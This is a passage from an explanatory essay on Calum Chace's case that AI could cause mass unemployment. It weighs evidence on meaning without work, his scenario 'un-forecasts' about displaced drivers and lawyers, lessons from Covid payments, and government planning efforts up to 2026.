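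Low prices would do even less to protect people's power. Smith (2016), in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*, reports a talk in which Harari linked the loss of economic power to the loss of political power. Workers can strike, and governments need their taxes, but people on HELP would have only their votes to defend the payment that replaced their wages. Gus Docker, who interviewed Chace for the Future of Life Institute, similarly said that horses today probably have better lives than the working horses of 1915 but have lost all influence, and that people would sacrifice them first in a crisis. Chace replied that humans are very different from horses. He also doubted that the rich would retreat to fortified islands and watch everyone else starve, saying "I don't think those people are like that". He may be right about most of them, but a society that relied on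 their goodwill would have very little protection if he were wrong.

### Would people miss their jobs?

Chace is much less worried about meaning. In the 2025 interview he called redistribution "by far the biggest challenge" and said meaning wasn't going to be an issue. He suspects people talk about meaning because the economic problem is too terrifying to think about. He seems to accept that some people need a job, since HELP lets them keep one, but he treats them as exceptions.

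Chace offers three examples of people who live well without jobs. European aristocrats, he says, had the best lives in their societies and did not suffer widespread despair. The comfortably-off retired people he knows are busy learning languages, playing instruments and organising bridge. Children, the example he finds completely convincing, can find meaning in arranging pebbles on a beach. Harari had similarly cited English country squires, ultra-orthodox Jews and children in *The meaning of life in a world without work*. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, found Harari's argument a little shallow.

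Chace adds that about 85% of workers are not really engaged in their jobs, which matches surveys by the polling company Gallup. But workers who are bored by their jobs can still miss them. Chace also says jobs provide structure, and that people find meaning in their relationships with colleagues.

The research on unemployment is less encouraging than his examples. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel (1933) found that people in the Austrian village of Marienthal did less with their free time after the textile factory that employed most of them closed. Loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. But the villagers were also desperately poor, whereas Chace is imagining a society that has solved the problem of income.

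A later German study is more favorable to Chace's view. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2010), in *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, found that unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but felt about as good over the course of a day. They were sadder during any given activity but could spend more of their time on ones they enjoyed. This suggests that their unhappiness comes largely from how they judge their situation, and much less from having nothing to do.

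Status probably explains a good deal of that judgement. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) followed Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their life satisfaction rose markedly, although their daily lives hardly changed. People who retired from a job felt much the same as before. A retired person is no longer failing to do what society expects. British early retirees described the same pressure in Johnian's *The rise and fall of retirement*. One man disliked thinking about how others saw him, because he supposed they thought he was older than he was or unable to keep up with his job. A cashier who had spent 44 years with one firm, however, felt due for a rest.

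The two groups also differ in choice and income. The retired people Chace knows have money and mostly decided when to stop working, whereas unemployed people usually want a job and cannot get one. Income alone does not seem to be enough to make people happy. Graeber (2018), in *Bullshit Jobs*, describes people who are unhappy even though their employers pay them to do nothing. They have a wage and the respectability of a job, but they can't spend the day as they like, so their unhappiness does not show that people with the same income and control of their time would be miserable.

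The aristocrats are the least useful comparison, because they had land, authority and a rank above nearly everybody else. Not everyone can have such a rank, just as not everyone can have a Hermès handbag. But the aristocrats do show that the link between jobs and dignity is not permanent. According to Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, people before industrialisation had little sense that work was dignified in itself, and their place in a close social world defined them. If almost nobody had a job, the stigma of unemployment might fade, as it does at retirement.

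It would fade much more slowly while 40% of adults were jobless and the other 60% still worked. Young people would probably suffer most, since they have no career behind them to justify a rest. Docker asked about despair among the young during the pandemic, and Chace agreed that losing the chance of a career is "devastating" for them as long as work determines their status.

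## What does Chace want governments to do now?

Chace wants governments to work out in advance what they would do if most people could no longer earn a living. He does not ask them to introduce a generous universal income today. He makes the request most precisely in a paragraph of his book that is reproduced in Transpolitica's *OmniFuturists*. He argues there that mass unemployment looks likely but not certain, so society should "devote some resource" to working out a response in case it happens. A group of futurists took up the suggestion in 2022 and began meeting online to write their own responses. One can agree that governments should plan for this without accepting Chace's dates, since governments prepare for floods that have only a small chance of happening in any given year.

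Chace recommends scenario planning, which means working out responses to several possible futures without assuming that any one of them will happen. In a note to his first un-forecast, he argues that predictions are almost always wrong, but that people who have thought through enough careful scenarios can react faster when a dangerous trend begins. Scenarios can also show which policies would work in only some futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can look for measures that would work in all of them.

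Chace sometimes asks for more than this. In an article from the pandemic years, he wanted society to identify the best possible economy without jobs, build a consensus around it and plan how to reach it. This would commit everyone to a particular goal, which for Chace is fully automated luxury capitalism. A finance ministry could study mass unemployment without accepting that goal, and would find such a study much easier to justify to voters.

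He would leave two popular ideas out of any plan. He thinks banning self-driving lorries to protect drivers would make the whole economy less competitive. He also thinks a tax on robots would be hard to define and unfair, because it would hit a firm that had replaced half its staff with machines but not a firm that had made the same product with machines from the start.

### Fear before unemployment

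Chace wants governments to start planning early because he expects panic before most of the jobs disappear. In a 2016 scenario, he imagined self-driving vehicles putting most of America's professional drivers out of work by the mid-2020s. Doctors, accountants and gardeners conclude that they will lose their jobs too. Some homeowners sell their homes to have cash when their incomes stop, and house prices tumble. The largest economies head for a severe recession, and populists gain strength everywhere because the established leaders have no sensible plan. In the happier version, there is a plan that people believe in, and they are more excited than scared.

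The economic part of this is plausible. People who expect to lose their income save more and put off large purchases, which can lead other people to lose their jobs. The political part is less certain. In a later article about "weaponised nostalgia", Chace himself argues that populism has less to do with economic hardship than with dislike of rapid change. If he is right, a convincing plan for people's incomes would calm only some of the reaction, because the change would still happen.

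Fear of losing jobs to AI does seem able to spread before many jobs are lost. Zhou Zhou's newsletter China Tech Bite reported in November 2026 that "AI steals my job" had replaced "China steals my job" as a campaign issue in many American states. Yet in August the Stanford Digital Economy Lab had found no widespread displacement of workers by AI.

### Five million drivers and 1.3 million lawyers

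Chace published the first un-forecast, which he insists is not a prediction, around the end of 2016 and set it in 2025. In it, self-driving trucks, buses, taxis and vans have become normal, and almost all of America's five million professional drivers have lost their jobs. A few have retrained as coders. Most live on welfare or on gig work that pays much less, and they are angry. The federal government, afraid of unrest or at least of losing elections, replaces 80% of their former income for two years.

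That calms the drivers, but other people on welfare protest because their benefits are much lower. Meanwhile, firms are laying off many thousands of the country's 1.3 million lawyers, who earned far more than the drivers did. The government knows it cannot afford to pay them all 80% of a lawyer's salary, but lawyers are good at getting attention for their complaints. Doctors, journalists and warehouse managers will be the next to lose their jobs.

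The story is only a few paragraphs long, yet it raises at least four questions that a government would do better to answer beforehand:

- **Precedent.** Whatever the first group gets, later groups will demand.
- **Fairness.** A driver who lost his job to a machine gets far more than a neighbour who lost hers through illness. Officials would also have to decide whose job a machine had taken. The United States had this difficulty for decades with its extra help for workers displaced by imports, since the Labor Department had to certify that imports were the cause.
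- **Duration.** Two years is long enough to retrain for another job, if there is one. If there isn't, the government has only postponed the anger.
- **Cost.** Suppose drivers earned $50,000 a year on average and lawyers $150,000. The drivers' payments would cost $200 billion a year. Even if every lawyer lost his or her job, theirs would cost $156 billion.

So the lawyers alone are not what makes the promise unaffordable. The trouble is everyone who comes after them. If d is the share of all wages that the displaced workers used to earn, and a tax on the remaining wages pays for the scheme, the tax rate has to be

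t = 0.8d / (1 − d)

The required tax on wages is about 9% when d is 10%, 34% when d is 30% and 80% when d is 50%. If d is above roughly 56%, no tax on wages would be enough. A government that had calculated this beforehand would probably not have offered the drivers 80% without a cap.

The 2016 series also has a scenario in which Austria introduces UBI alone. The rich move their money out despite strict controls, migrants arrive under European rules, and the economy collapses. The scenario is a caricature in places, but it shows that a government's options depend on what its neighbours do. Chace's happier version requires the United States and China, where the biggest AI companies are, to help fund a worldwide UBI.

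### What Covid payments showed

In an interview on 19 May 2026 with Future Around & Find Out, a podcast presented by the technologist Dan Blumberg, Chace said that failing to plan would be "humanity's biggest ever unforced error", a tennis term for a mistake made without pressure from the opponent. The interview also covered what the pandemic had accidentally taught governments about distributing money at scale. Chace thought that year that the Covid payments were the largest trial ever of something like UBI. In his view, they worked because they kept people who had stopped working from going hungry. They also showed him that even slow and incompetent governments can move very quickly in an emergency. But he thought the payments were ruinously expensive and that governments could not have kept them up for much longer.

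Chace does not think governments can safely improvise again. In *Forbes* in 2025, he argued that pandemics were nothing new and that society had a rough blueprint for them, but has none for the economic singularity.

The blueprint was less developed than Chace suggests, at least for economic support. In July 2020 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee said it was astonished that the British government had not considered in advance how to deal with the economic effects of an epidemic. The Treasury nevertheless announced its furlough scheme on 20 March 2020 and opened it to claims a month later. By coincidence, it paid 80% of wages, like the scheme in Chace's story. It capped payments at £2,500 a month, which limited how much high earners such as lawyers could receive.

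This counts partly against Chace, because a government without a plan got money to millions of people within weeks. But it could do so only because the tax office already had payroll records, and some people missing from them, such as those who had just changed jobs, got little or nothing. The United States added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefit, partly because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's wages. Most recipients received more than they had earned at work. Better preparation would have avoided some of these problems.

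Governments also expected furloughed workers to return to their jobs. They could borrow to pay for furlough because they expected the economy and tax revenue to recover. Payments to people whom machines had permanently replaced would have no end date, so Covid is better evidence of how quickly a government can pay people than of how long it can afford to do so.

### The warning that didn't come

By 2025, nothing like the drivers' story had happened. Driverless taxis carried passengers in a few American cities, but people still drove nearly all the country's trucks, buses and vans.

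Chace calls the story an un-forecast, so the wrong date does not refute it. But he made a similar forecast in earnest in *Don't panic*, around 2018. He expected fully self-driving vehicles to go on sale within the coming decade, perhaps within five years. He thought very few professional drivers would be left within 15 or 20 years, and that panic would start "in a decade or so". The five-year guess was too early, and the date for the panic has not quite arrived.

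He called self-driving vehicles the likely "canary in the coal mine" because a lorry with no driver is much harder to ignore than translation software, and most people would know somebody who used to drive for a living. The May 2026 interview discussed why the cars "didn't wake us up". His own argument partly explains this. He expected people to take fright when they saw both the machines and drivers losing their jobs, but so far they have seen the machines only in a few places, and without the mass layoffs. Human inertia, which he said in *Forbes* holds back automation, would account for some of the delay. Robotaxis are also arriving one city at a time, which gives people plenty of time to get used to them.

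A scenario can be useful even if its date is wrong, provided its questions don't depend on the date. The questions here, about precedent, fairness, duration and cost, would be just as awkward if call-centre staff were the first to lose their jobs. The choice of occupation matters more, because a government that had taken the scenario literally and built a programme for drivers would have prepared for the wrong group. By 2026 the signs of trouble were mainly in white-collar hiring. Officials may also ignore the next warning after repeated false alarms.

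Chace has since changed his mind about the sequence too. In the un-forecast, one profession after another loses its jobs, which he now calls a misapprehension. If he is right that job losses will come as an avalanche, drivers and lawyers will apply for help in the same few months. Precedent will hardly matter then, and the government will mainly need to be able to pay almost everybody at once. Otherwise, the un-forecast is the better guide. This is a good argument for having several scenarios, though Chace tends to present his latest one as the most likely.

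### Chace's own campaign

Chace has been making this appeal for a decade. In September 2016 the *Guardian* published his piece *Our job now is to consider a future without work*. He later helped set up the Economic Singularity Club, a think tank, to discuss technological unemployment and influence how it turns out. The club's first project was *Stories from 2045*, a collection of its members' stories about life during and after the economic singularity. It launched the book in January 2019 at the Reform Club in London, where a small robot named Sparky read out a story written by an AI. (Chace admitted that it wasn't a very good story.)

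The club hoped the book would persuade political leaders to take the subject more seriously. Two-thirds of the stories are positive, because Chace thinks Hollywood has made enough dystopias. That balance may reduce panic, but it is odd for contingency planning, where bad outcomes need most of the attention. The proceeds go to a charitable foundation. Chace's podcast biography now calls the think tank the Economic Singularity Foundation.

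The podcast is now his main platform for the subject. In London Futurists' *The Economic Singularity, Bletchley Park, and the Future of AI* (2023), he and Wood argued that the British government's AI safety summit that November should discuss the subject. In 2026 they began a series on how an economy could make a success of full automation. Besides Ritchie, London Futurists lists guests including Adrian Brown of the Windfall Trust and the economist Steve Keen, a long-standing critic of the economics profession.

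### What others had started by late 2026

Chace used to complain that economists were in denial. On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, sixteen of them Nobel laureates, published a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, says in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", which is close to Chace's own view. Within days the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), and they ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right.

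*We Must Act Now* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) shares Chace's urgency, but not necessarily his view of what is coming. Fortune (2026) points out that the statement offers warnings but no answers. The statement calls for institutions that steer AI "in a direction that complements humans". Chace expects AI to complement most workers only until it can replace them, and he wants a plan for the outcome that the signatories hope to prevent.

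Britain has gone furthest towards what he asked for. On 8 June 2026 it founded the AI Economics Institute, chaired by the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson. One of the institute's two core functions is to develop models and scenarios. The UK government's prospectus, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), promises short-, medium- and long-term scenarios covering jobs, prices and the public finances. These will explore different speeds of AI adoption and different ways the economy might adjust.

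That is only the first half of scenario planning in Chace's sense. The prospectus does not mention mass unemployment, and the institute does not set policy, so somebody else would have to turn a scenario into a prepared response. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reports that the government has scrapped the science and technology department, one of the institute's two parent departments, and given its work to a new business department. The UK government also plans to open the institute to cooperation with other G7 countries, but only to share information and evidence, which falls far short of Chace's global fund.

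In July Kate Dearden became Minister for the Future of Work, but "AI and the workforce" comes last among the 13 responsibilities the UK government lists for her, which include the Post Office, product safety and Covid loans. In May, as a more junior minister, she had told Parliament that officials were monitoring AI's effects on jobs so that the government could respond quickly. Chace thinks there will eventually be hardly any jobs, but the response Dearden had in mind, according to Parallel Parliament's *Conditions of Employment* (2026), was training to help people "prepare for future jobs".

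The closest match to his request is *AI is coming. Prepare for the worst*, by Wiltshire and Chang of the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank. They think mass unemployment is unlikely but conceivable, and want policymakers to analyse scenarios and make practical contingency plans. They also suggest measures for the government to have ready, including a shorter working week, individual accounts to pay for retraining, and unemployment insurance that pays people a share of their former income for a limited time. This insurance is almost the same as the drivers' scheme in Chace's un-forecast, so his four questions apply to it directly.

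### Would smaller disruptions be a better use of the time?

Many people think this kind of planning is a distraction. Future Around & Find Out reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has called talk of a jobs apocalypse "unhelpful marketing, bad economics, and worse history". The firm has an obvious interest because it invests in AI companies, but plenty of economists with no such interest also doubt that mass unemployment is coming. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) mentions a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, in which eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth.

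The harm researchers can measure so far is much narrower. The August research from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab also found that the AI employment gap for young workers had widened to 19%. A minister with 13 responsibilities may have time for only one AI problem, and new graduates who cannot find a first job need help now.

Chace expects the period of ever faster job changes, which he calls "the Churn", to last ten to thirty years, and he wants better welfare and faster retraining to help workers through it. But his warnings about starvation and the end of all jobs attract much more attention than his advice on retraining. By his own theory, these warnings also carry a risk. He predicts that people will panic when they realise their jobs are in danger and nobody has a plan, and publicity makes them realise this sooner, while there is still no plan.

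But the two kinds of preparation overlap a good deal. A payment system that can reach anyone within weeks would be useful in a recession, in the Churn or in an avalanche, and so would a decision about how much of a lost wage to replace, up to what limit and for how long. Governments could start on both without settling who is right about the end of paid work. Taxing the owners of AI heavily enough to support most of the population makes sense only if Chace is right, so for now officials need only work out how they would introduce such a tax.
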